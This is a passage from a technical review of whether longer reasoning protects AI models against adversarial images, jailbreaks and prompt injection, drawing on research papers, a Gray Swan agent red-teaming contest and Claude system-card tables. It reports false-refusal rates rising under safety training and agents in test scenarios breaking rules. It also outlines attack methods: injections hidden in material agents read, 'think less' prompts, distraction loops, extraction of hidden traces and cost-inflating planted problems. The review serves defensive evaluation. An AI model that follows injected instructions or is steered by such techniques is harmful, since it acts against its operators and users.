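The same instruction greatly helped the most robust model, did almost nothing for the middle one and, if anything, hurt the weakest. These figures average only two runs. The benefit also depended on the experimenters beginning the model's answer with a correct description of the players, so that the model only had to stop there. Without that opening, the instruction had little effect even on Delta2. When they replaced the opening with random tokens, Delta2's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3.

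These LLaVA models don't produce long reasoning traces, so McDonald and colleagues next added compute more crudely, by repeating a helpful statement in the prompt. The statement gave the correct shape, color or texture of an object, and the attacker wanted the model to give a wrong one. When the attacker was allowed large pixel changes, the attack on Delta2 took an average of 25 steps with no statement, 51 with one and 63 with five. On LLaVA-v1.5, the same change raised the average only from 6 steps to 7. Delta2's increase from 51 to 63 is within the margin of error, but a second version of the experiment, with slightly different wording, shows a clearer increase, from 40 to 61. Much of the benefit comes from including the statement at all, and repeating it adds less.

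FARE also benefited when the attacker could make only small changes to the pixels, closer to those it was trained on. Its average rose from 19 steps to 27. This is some of the better evidence for RICH, because the model stayed the same and only the distance between the attack and the training data changed.

The researchers then returned to Attack-Bard, the 200 altered photographs on which longer thinking had lowered attack success against o1 by only seven points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on these pictures from 62% to 73% for Delta2 and from 56% to 65.5% for FARE. LLaVA-v1.5 rose from 38% to 44.5%, which did not meet their strict threshold for statistical significance. The gains for FARE and LLaVA-v1.5 differ by only six pictures, though (19 versus 13). The contrast is sharper with Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a much larger model without this adversarial training. Its accuracy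 rose from 63.5% to 68.5% on the unaltered pictures but barely moved on the altered ones, from 27% to 27.5%. Size alone is evidently not enough for step-by-step reasoning to help against these attacks.

The last test used a real reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. McDonald and colleagues retrained its image encoder on altered pictures and used budget forcing to make both versions reason for up to thousands of tokens. With more reasoning, only the retrained version became significantly more robust. In one example, both versions were given an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained version's 2,048-token trace contained 28 mentions of the snout. The original version's trace contained four and described the snout as absent, and its answer was wrong.

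However, more robust models don't always gain more from longer thinking. When the researchers varied the retraining, some versions were more accurate on altered pictures from the start but improved less with longer thinking. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the available gain. A developer may therefore be able to get some of the same robustness by training the model once, rather than by having it think longer on every request. Those versions were also less accurate on ordinary pictures, so this training may reduce accuracy there.

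McDonald and colleagues tested RICH only on models that process images, but it fits the text results fairly well. An instruction hidden in a web page is ordinary English, so a language model can easily read it and apply a rule about it. The optimized vectors in OpenAI's soft-token attack resemble nothing in the training data, and thinking helped less reliably there. The hypothesis also assumes that the training data is sound. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) found that a larger thinking budget doesn't reliably remove an attack that is in the training data itself.

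### Refusals that thinking rarely changes

RICH doesn't explain why thinking does so little for harmful requests, since Qwen3-8B has no trouble reading a plainly worded request. The Qwen3 models are useful for studying this because a user can turn their thinking on or off without changing any parameters. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that, on 2,000 harmful prompts, turning thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found reasoning models more vulnerable to jailbreaks under every prompt-based defense it tested. But *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made only the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier, and made the mid-sized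 ones safer.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for when a model settles on refusing or complying. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which look suspicious. They recorded each model's internal activations at the first token of the trace, before any visible reasoning, and trained a linear probe, a very small classifier, to predict from those activations whether the final answer would be a refusal.

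The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the set of prompts. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random prompt the model will refuse above a random prompt it will answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A control classifier that saw only the first word did little better than guessing. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

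Being able to predict a decision early doesn't show that later reasoning is useless. Some requests are so clear that a model should settle them at once, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also tested whether the reasoning could change the outcome. They generated eight traces per prompt, cut each at several points and had the model answer eight times from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among those eight answers, then

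$$4q(1-q)$$

is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Once the model had written a fifth of its trace, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.19. The rest of the trace, four fifths of what the operator pays for, rarely changed the decision.

The first fifth might still have mattered, so the comparison with thinking turned off is more informative. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same outcome, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Changing the outcome for up to 30% of prompts would be valuable if a model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, but no model did both. With thinking on, GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, while the other three models tended to comply more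 with both.

Thinking mostly traded less harmful compliance for more false refusals, and an operator can make the same trade with far less compute. One defense in the study adds a five-word safety reminder at the start of the reasoning trace. It cut Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised false refusals from 21.2% to 49.1%. Forcing the models to think beyond their natural stopping point had little effect on either rate.

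These results come from open models of moderate size, with no adaptive attacks. Four fifths of the harmful prompts were jailbreak-style, but they came from a fixed list. The study therefore can't show whether longer thinking would hinder an attacker who revises each attempt, as it modestly did in OpenAI's campaign with human red-teamers.

Thinking also failed to help in two studies of tasks other than refusal. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that sources with impossible statistics swayed Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B about as much as sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested models whose only job was to detect attacks. Every model tested did better without thinking than with a small thinking budget, on a score that counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

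### More thinking, but not about safety

A long trace may also contain very little reasoning about whether to comply. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity and counted the safety-related sentences in its traces. The average trace grew from 371 tokens at the simplest level to 1,096 at the most complex, and attack success rose from 9% to 58%. The safety-related share of the trace fell from 55% to 25% when the model refused, and from 27% to 6% when the attack worked.

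Multiplying these shares by the average trace lengths gives roughly 200 tokens of safety reasoning in refusals at the simplest level and about 270 at the most complex. The attacker's extra material tripled the length of the trace, but the model used nearly all the additional tokens to work through the task. A defender who looked only at trace length would think the model had been more careful.

Wei and colleagues argue that safety reasoning has to grow with the complexity of the attack. In their simplified mathematical model, a prompt is an even mixture of one harmful concept, $c_0$, and k harmless ones:

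$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}\left(c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_k\right)$$

As the attacker adds harmless concepts, the harmful one makes up less of the prompt. Under the proof's assumptions, the model can refuse only if the number of safety judgments in the trace grows at least in proportion to k.

The experiment supports this argument less than it seems to. A model that is going to refuse will write more about why, so the high share in refusals may result from the decision rather than cause it. The early signal that Ri and colleagues found makes this more likely.

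A better test is to train a model to reason more about safety and see whether it becomes more robust. RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) first trains the model to begin its reasoning with a safety analysis. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when the depth of that analysis suits the complexity of the prompt. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, attack success against Qwen3-8B fell from 62.3% to 7.4%. On another benchmark, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.2% to 90.4%.

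The retrained Qwen3-1.7B refused all of the benchmark's plain requests, but two adaptive attacks, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 17% and 19% of the time on the same benchmark. The rewriting model was also a Qwen with only 1.7 billion parameters, so a more capable attacker would probably succeed more often.

Ri and colleagues later retested RAPO with harder harmless prompts. RAPO cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 34.7%, but raised its false refusal rate from 6% to 35%. On Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, both rates rose. Training a model to think about safety can reduce attack success, but much of the reduction seems to come from refusing more prompts of all kinds.

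### Conditions to verify before relying on thinking

An operator who wants to use reasoning effort as a defense should check the following on the actual model and product:

1. The prompt states a clear rule and separates untrusted text from instructions. Run the test without the rule as well, to see how much of the protection depends on it.
2. The model can do its ordinary task on attacked inputs at low effort. If it can't tell what an altered picture shows, thinking for longer will probably waste money.
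3. "Thinking off" really means off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines whether six models stop writing out their reasoning when the user disables it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, the researchers verified this for two of four model families. A baseline that still reasons will hide part of the effect, good or bad.
4. The figures show tokens spent and not only the limit. At the medium setting in *ReasonLab*, models used 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens available to them. Raising a limit that the model never approaches can't be expected to change its behavior.
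5. The comparison uses one model at different settings. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them, and in one comparison the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. That is a warning about the training, and it doesn't reveal what a longer trace would do.
6. The test adds compute in the same way as the product will. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes lengthening one trace from sampling several answers and from searching over partial ones, and warns against treating them as interchangeable. Wu and colleagues tested only the first.
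7. The attacker can't read the trace. Wu and colleagues found that longer traces reduced robustness when they counted what the trace itself revealed.
8. The attacker may adapt to each effort level separately. An attack tuned to low effort may fail at high effort only because nobody has tuned it again.
9. False refusals and completed tasks appear next to attack success, with harmless test requests that look suspicious.
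10. The prompts and the judge stay the same throughout. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, three of the studies above report success rates of about 41%, 62% and 86% on prompts from WildJailbreak. Different samples and judges could account for much of that gap, which is larger than most of the effects of thinking.
11. The result survives a rerun on another day. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), an attack on Qwen3-32B with thinking off and one particular defense in place failed in all 40 runs in April 2026, succeeded every time in June and failed in all seven runs in October. The researchers therefore make no general claim about reasoning models.

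## Testing deployed agents with thinking on and off

Most of the experiments so far used artificial settings, such as arithmetic with tagged text or reasoning cut off after 100 tokens. A company that buys an agent needs to know whether thinking protects the product it will use. The most direct test is to attack the same agent with thinking on and then off. A public competition in 2025 allowed a rough version of this comparison, and Anthropic has since published more detailed ones for its Claude models.

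### A public competition against 22 models

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The organizers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools, ran them on 22 models from eight developers, and hid from participants which model they were attacking. In one scenario, a medical clerk agent could look up 100 patients and had to refuse to show one patient's records to another. In another, a sales agent could not legally charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and the attacker had to make it charge at least $350.

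More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports a higher overall attack success rate, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. Attackers succeeded much more often when they hid instructions in material the agent would read (27.1%) than when they wrote to the agent directly (5.7%). The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, at 36.8% for hidden instructions and 4.2% for direct attacks. The paper calls both methods prompt injection, although the direct attacks are jailbreaks under the stricter definition.

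Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without reasoning, was only marginally more robust with reasoning on, and longer reasoning had a negligible benefit for OpenAI's o3-mini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls this evidence inconclusive and suggests that extra reasoning may help only when the model uses it to look for attacks. That suggestion fits Wei and colleagues' finding that a long reasoning trace can contain very little reasoning about safety.

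More capable models were not reliably more robust either. The paper compares each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with its vulnerability to attacks that had worked on other models. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often on models with higher scores, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

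Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario. Gray Swan later collected 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming) and ran them on 19 models. With a single query, attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded in nearly all of the scenarios for most models. If attackers can keep trying, a marginal gain in robustness from thinking would delay a successful attack but rarely prevent one.

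### Claude on three surfaces

A system card reports the tests a developer ran on a new model. Anthropic's cards give attack success rates for prompt injection by surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. In coding, the agent reads and edits software; in computer use, it operates a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard; and in browser use, it visits web pages. For many models, the cards also give results with "extended thinking" on and off, and with safeguards on and off. The safeguards are mainly classifiers that look for injected instructions and warn the model or block an action.

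The table shows the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The February rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and the June rows come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which also covers earlier models. The July rows come from the card for Opus 5, for which Anthropic tested the browser agent with a stronger set of safeguards. The September rows come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

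| Surface | Model | Card | Thinking on | Thinking off | On, with safeguards | Off, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | Feb. | 18.3% | 31.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | Feb. | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | Feb. | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.6 | June | 12.71% | 45.26% | 2.99% | 8.70% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | June | 7.03% | 17.44% | 2.09% | 4.11% |
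| Coding | Opus 5 | Sept. | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.39% | 0.42% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | Sept. | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.20% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | Feb. | 41.8% | 19.0% | 25.2% | 12.8% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | Feb. | 28.0% | 35.4% | 17.3% | 18.8% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | Feb. | 17.8% | 20.0% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.6 | June | 12.0% | 14.4% | 6.21% | 6.32% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | June | 7.14% | 6.21% | 5.11% | 3.75% |
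| Computer use | Mythos Preview | June | 0.43% | – | 0.32% | – |
| Browser use | Sonnet 4.6 | June | 50.7% | 47.3% | 24.7% | 10.9% |
| Browser use | Opus 4.8 | June | 31.5% | 17.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Browser use | Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 4.30% | 0% | 0% |
| Browser use | Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93% | 1.01% | 0% | 0% |

Comparisons within a row of the table are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the attacks and scenarios changed between cards. For coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For browser use, the June and July cards used attacks by professional red-teamers.

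Without safeguards, thinking lowered the attack success rate in 10 of the 16 comparisons, raised it in five and made no difference in one. It helped most in coding, where it cut the rate by more than half for Opus 4.8 and by almost three quarters for Sonnet 4.6. The attacker had trained against Sonnet 4.6, so that model's rates with and without thinking are probably both inflated. On computer use, thinking more than doubled the rate for Sonnet 4.5 but lowered it slightly for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

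Thinking was most clearly harmful in the browser. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with thinking on and 17.8% with it off. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios with thinking and in 60 without. If the scenarios were independent, this gap would be about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, thinking also made Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 more vulnerable, but not Opus 4.6.

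It isn't clear why coding is different. One possible reason is that agents on the other two surfaces read much of their input from screenshots. McDonald and colleagues found that reasoning helped little when a model had trouble interpreting an attacked image. But the injections in these tests are instructions that a model can read, so this explanation may not apply, and the comparison doesn't test it.

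Safeguards usually reduced attack success more than thinking did. For Opus 4.6 on computer use, thinking alone reduced the rate from 20.0% to 17.8%, safeguards alone to 10.0%, and the two together to 9.7%. An operator already running safeguards in that setting would gain almost nothing per attempt from the extra tokens. For Opus 4.8 on coding, however, thinking halved the rate even with safeguards on. For Sonnet 4.6 in the browser, adding thinking to safeguards more than doubled the rate. The tables don't include token counts for either setting, so we can't calculate how much extra compute the improvements took.

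### The benchmark on which thinking hurt Opus 4.6

The February card reports that the chance of at least one of 100 indirect attacks in the ART benchmark succeeding against Opus 4.6 was 21.7% with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic said this differed from earlier Claude models, which were more robust with thinking. It could not investigate further because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's answers private.

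The gap of 6.9 percentage points amounts to about 1.3 of the 19 scenarios in this part of the benchmark, so one scenario that happens to go badly with thinking on would account for most of it. The result is also less unusual than the description suggests, since the same card shows the much larger harm to Sonnet 4.5 on computer use.

### A switch that did not switch

Some of the published "thinking off" figures were wrong. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had run Claude 5 models with thinking on in tests labeled "without thinking". The newest models think by default, and the test program had left the setting blank instead of turning thinking off. The July card, for example, gave Opus 5 an attack success rate in coding of 0.56% with thinking and 0.41% without, which suggested that thinking made the model slightly less robust. In the corrected test, the rates were 2.68% with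 thinking and 3.61% without, which suggests that thinking helped slightly.

The table uses the corrected coding figures. It leaves out the computer-use comparisons for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which came from the same attacking program before the correction. The browser test is Anthropic's own, so the correction doesn't obviously apply to it.

Comparable figures for other developers are hard to find. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has a single section on prompt injection, which tests known attacks on connectors. Gray Swan's newer benchmark includes models from several developers, but Anthropic notes that all of them ran with thinking on, so the results allow comparisons between models but don't show what thinking contributes to any of them.

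### What 200 tries reveal

A single attempt against Opus 4.6 on computer use, with thinking on and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{200} \approx 1 - 10^{-17}$$

which is certainty for any practical purpose. The reported figure is 78.6%. Under the independence assumption, an attacker would get there after only about eight tries.

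The explanation is that 78.6% is a share of scenarios. The later cards give 14 scenarios for this test, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. The attacker broke 11 of them at least once and failed 200 times in each of the other three. So the chance of success differs greatly from one scenario to another, and the right formula averages over scenarios:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \left[ 1 - (1 - p_s)^k \right]$$

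Here S is the number of scenarios, k is the number of tries and $p_s$ is the chance that one try succeeds in scenario s. As an invented example, suppose that chance is 22.7% in 11 scenarios and zero in the other three. The average success rate is then 17.8% for a single try and 78.6% after 200 tries, matching both published figures. In this example, the attacker would get nearly all of the successes within the first 20 tries.

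The real rates are surely less tidy. Even 200 failures don't prove that a scenario is safe. If tries within a scenario are independent, that many failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per try. The formula also ignores the attacker's ability to learn from its failures. Learning should make later tries more likely to succeed, so the three unbroken scenarios are more impressive than the formula implies.

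Opus 5 is a more extreme case. With thinking on and no safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts on computer use succeeded, or about 15. Anthropic reports that all of them were in one of the 14 scenarios. If success had been equally likely everywhere, around nine scenarios would have broken at least once. The success rate was about 7.5% in the vulnerable scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of them. A company whose agent does a task similar to the vulnerable one has a serious problem, while most others may have very little to worry about from this attacker.

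### Why a single-attempt rate is a poor basis for a purchase

With thinking on and no safeguards, a single attack on computer use succeeds 28.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6, which is more than a third lower. After 200 attempts, the success rate is 78.6% for both models, so the newer model's advantage disappears if an attacker can keep trying.

The share of successful attempts and the number of broken scenarios can move in opposite directions. For Opus 4.8 on computer use, thinking raised the share of successful attempts from 6.21% to 7.14% but reduced the number of broken scenarios from nine to seven. With only 14 scenarios, neither difference is good evidence of an effect. Safeguards halved the share of successful attempts against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on, yet the number of broken scenarios rose from six to nine. A scenario counts as broken if any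 of its 200 attempts succeeds, so a few chance successes can change the total. Anthropic saw a similar rise for Mythos 5 in coding, from 8 to 11 broken scenarios out of 40 with safeguards on, and found the difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A rate measured without safeguards is also a poor guide to the rate with them. In the browser, with thinking on and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. With the safeguards in use at the time, the rates were 0.5% and 6.5%, a thirteenfold difference. Anthropic's updated safeguards later reduced them to 0.08% and zero. Buyers should therefore test the whole product in the configuration they will use.

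Which success rate matters most depends on the attacker. If someone sends the same malicious email to 1,000 companies, the single-attempt rate roughly predicts how many agents will follow its instructions. At 17.8%, that is about 178, assuming the tested tasks resemble the real ones. If someone targets one particular company, the rate that matters is the one after as many tries as the company's monitoring would allow, which might be three or 3,000. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target's system and risk detection each time they try. A company can count on detection only if it logs failed injections and responds to them.

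A more useful report would give the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries for each type of task, along with the number of scenarios and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. In its browser tests, Anthropic counts only attacks the model viewed, or chooses environments where it always views them, so an agent can't score well by never reaching the attack. These rates still don't show whether the agent finished the user's task.

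### Training, thinking and attackers change together

The computer-use rate with thinking on falls from 41.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.43% for Mythos Preview, far more than thinking lowered it for any one model. Training probably accounts for much of this improvement, but the attacker also changes from card to card, which can affect the rate enormously. The table therefore can't be read simply as a history of how Claude became more robust.

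In a rare direct example from the February card, an older version of the attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.6 on computer use when thinking was on. Without thinking, its success rate was 0.29% on one attempt and 7.14% within 200. Because Opus 4.5 had also reached zero with thinking, Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. That attacker's single-attempt success rate against Opus 4.6 was 17.8% with thinking and 20.0% without. Thinking seemed to eliminate the risk from the weaker attacker but prevented only about a tenth of the stronger one's single-attempt successes.

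The coding results could mislead a reader in the other direction. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.0% of the time in February, while attacks on the later Opus 4.8 without thinking succeeded 17.44% of the time in June. The newer model could be worse, or the attacker could have improved. The problem is clearer with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same parameters. With thinking on, 0.45% of coding attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in June, and 9.70% succeeded against Fable 5 in September. One known change is that in the September test Anthropic let other safety classifiers pass some requests to the older and more vulnerable Opus 4.8, as they do in its products. That may explain part of the twentyfold increase, but the two figures alone can't show how much.

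In a one-week contest described in the Sonnet 5 card, Gray Swan paid expert human red-teamers for successful injections in 11 new scenarios. Opus 4.8 ran with high thinking effort and without the product's additional protections. The red-teamers succeeded in 0.07% of attempts on computer use, about a hundredth of Shade's 7.14%. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Anthropic allowed each person at most one successful attack per scenario and model, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Shade had also practiced on the scenarios in its test. Still, the choice of attacker and scenario changed the measured rate far more than turning thinking on or off did.

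Comparing the same model with thinking on and off removes differences in training, but an attacker that practiced mainly on models with thinking on may have found weaknesses specific to that setting. The amount of thinking can also vary while thinking is on. Opus 4.6 has four effort levels, and in its adaptive mode the model sets the amount of thinking for each request, so two tests with thinking on could use very different numbers of tokens.

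To separate the effects of training, thinking and the attacker, a developer would have to test an old and a new model against both an old and a new attacker, at several effort levels for each combination. Comparing the models against the same attacker would show the effect of training, and comparing effort levels within a model would show the effect of thinking. Comparing thinking on and off is no longer possible for some models. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 only with thinking on, because customers who use the model through its API can't turn thinking off.

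## Ways that longer reasoning weakens the defense

Thinking made some Claude agents easier to hijack, and the published success rates don't show why. Other experiments have found several ways a longer reasoning trace can help an attacker, who may be able to read the trace, cut it short, misdirect it, or make it so long that the operator can't afford it. A deployer can detect or limit each of these, though some of the remedies conflict with each other.

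### Traces that an attacker can read

Wu and colleagues found that longer traces made open models more resistant to prompt injection and prompt extraction, but they judged only the final answer. Anyone who runs an open model can read its trace, and some commercial services, such as xAI's Grok in 2025, also display their models' traces. A password that appears in a visible trace has leaked, even if the final answer leaves it out.

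Their argument for why length then becomes a liability is simple. Call a token harmful if it reveals a secret or breaks a rule. A trace with a harmful token among its first 100 still contains that token when it reaches 200, so the chance of at least one can't fall as the trace grows. If each token independently has the same small probability p of being harmful, the chance follows the formula for repeated attack attempts, with the trace's L tokens in place of the tries:

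$$P(\text{at least one harmful token}) = 1 - (1-p)^L$$

With p = 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, this is about 1% for a 100-token trace and 80% for a 16,000-token trace.

Wu and colleagues then applied their three tests to the reasoning traces instead of the final answers. R1-Qwen-14B, one of the open models, was robust in about 90% of injection cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

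The direction of these results follows from the counting rule, since later tokens can't undo a harmful one. Their sizes are more informative because they don't fit a constant, independent risk per token. Under that assumption, if 90% of traces are clean after 100 tokens, p must be about 0.001, and only about one trace in 20 million should still be clean after 16,000. The published figure of "below 20%" doesn't quite rule that out, but the results for harmful requests do. On those requests, even a model with 95% clean traces at 100 tokens should have had almost none at 16,000, and the actual drop was far smaller.

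The risk probably varies with the prompt and the position in the trace. Some prompts may never lead the model to the harmful content, while others do so almost immediately, when the model restates what it has read. The formula explains why exposure grows with length, but it isn't reliable for extrapolating from short traces to long ones.

Wu and colleagues point out that how much a harmful token matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page usually cares about the final output. If the model answers a planted question in its reasoning but leaves the answer out of its output, this counts as a failure in the test, but the attacker has gained little. In prompt extraction, the attacker succeeds if they can read the secret in the trace. With harmful requests, the trace may contain dangerous instructions that the final answer withholds. A deployer who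 displays traces should therefore keep secrets out of the prompt and run any output filter on the trace as well as the answer. Hiding the trace is simpler, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly did so when Wu and colleagues were writing.

### Hidden traces that call tools

Hiding a model's reasoning trace doesn't always keep it from an attacker. In a Gray Swan contest that Wu and colleagues describe, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

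A more serious problem arises when a model calls tools while it reasons. If the model sends an email partway through its trace, the email goes out even if no one can read the trace. More reasoning can correct a mistaken thought, but it can't undo an action. As with exposed tokens, a longer trace creates more opportunities for a bad tool call.

Wu and colleagues tested this on open models without real tools by telling them in the prompt that they could call tools within their reasoning. Phi-4-reason resisted all the injected attempts to trigger unsafe calls with a budget of 100 tokens, and about 87% of them with 8,000. The simulation doesn't measure how often a commercial model with working tools would fail. The model may also have resisted every attempt at 100 tokens only because it had little room to call anything.

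The remedy is to check every tool call before it runs and apply the same permissions during reasoning as afterward. Developers can delay calls with lasting effects, such as payments, until the model has finished reasoning.

### Attacks that make the model think less

A reasoning model adjusts how long it thinks about each request within its effort setting, and an attacker can influence it to think for less time. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack. Their red-teamers found a prompt that discourages thinking, and the researchers combined it with 64 examples of the wrong behavior. That many examples were enough to defeat the models when they thought very little.

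The new attack succeeded more often than the standard version, which uses only examples of the wrong behavior. It was much more effective on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and it reduced o1-mini's thinking more. Zaremba and colleagues caution that a different prompt might work on o1-preview.

This matters for their main result because an operator who pays for high effort may not get it. They checked whether their other attacks had also been shortening the model's thinking unnoticed. In most cases the model thought for about as long under attack as it did otherwise, and in some it thought for longer.

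An operator can detect this kind of attack by counting thinking tokens, even when the attacker's text looks harmless. The operator would record how much thinking each type of task normally gets at each effort setting, and flag requests that fall well below that range. Most flags will be false alarms, because easy questions also get little thinking. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the threshold flags every attack along with the 1% of ordinary requests that get the least thinking, about 100 of every 101 flags will be false.

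Blocking all of those requests would be a mistake, but rerunning them with a minimum trace length would add only about 1% to the number of requests. Budget forcing can impose such a minimum on an open model, while API customers depend on the provider to offer one. However, a minimum guarantees only that the model generates the tokens, and an attacker's prompt may have led the model to spend them on something else.

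### Long traces that go nowhere

Zaremba and colleagues also found that, at every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of traces that used the most compute than at the median. In those long traces, the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. The study's automated attacker sometimes exploited this by distracting the model with work unrelated to the rules.

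That seems to contradict the finding that more thinking lowers attack success. But one result compares effort settings, and the other compares requests within a setting. As an invented example, suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time at low effort. At high effort they succeed 4% of the time on most requests, but on 5% of requests the model gets stuck, and there they succeed 30% of the time. The overall rate at high effort is

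$$0.95 \times 4\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 5.3\%$$

The higher setting is still a large improvement, even though its longest traces are the most vulnerable.

The comparison doesn't show whether the extra thinking caused the failures, because the longest traces may come from harder questions or stronger attacks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) help separate these explanations in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, although their experiments had no attacker. They asked trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added up to five irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of code. In one version, they varied the thinking budget. In the other, they left the reasoning length to the model, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The second version compares answers to the same question, so differences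 in question difficulty can't explain its result.

With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its traces grew, both when it was given a reasoning budget and when it chose how long to reason. Since a larger budget lowered accuracy, the extra thinking was probably a cause. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when it chose how long to reason, so its long traces may have been mostly a result of its reasoning having already gone wrong. On logic puzzles, o3-mini did better at higher effort settings, but when it chose how long to reason, its longer traces were less accurate than its shorter ones. Zaremba and colleagues found the same combination under attack.

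All three are 2025 models. They did not lose accuracy on standard arithmetic tests when they thought for longer, so the distractions seem to matter. In the reasoning traces, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant material, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

A deployer can find the effort level at which attack success stops falling and set the token limit slightly above what the model normally uses at that level. An unusually long trace is a reason to stop the run and restart it with only the material the task needs, or to pass the request to a person. Some hard but legitimate tasks also need long traces, so the deployer should measure how many of these tasks the limit cuts off.

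### Attacks on cost

If a model spends more tokens on harder material, anyone who supplies that material can slow the service down or raise its bill without needing to change the model's answers. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, planted laborious but harmless problems in text that a model retrieves to answer a question. The model worked on the planted problem in its reasoning trace and then usually answered the user's question about as well as before, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per question.

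| Model | Short passages, normal | Short passages, attacked | Long articles, normal | Long articles, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 570 | 7,150 |
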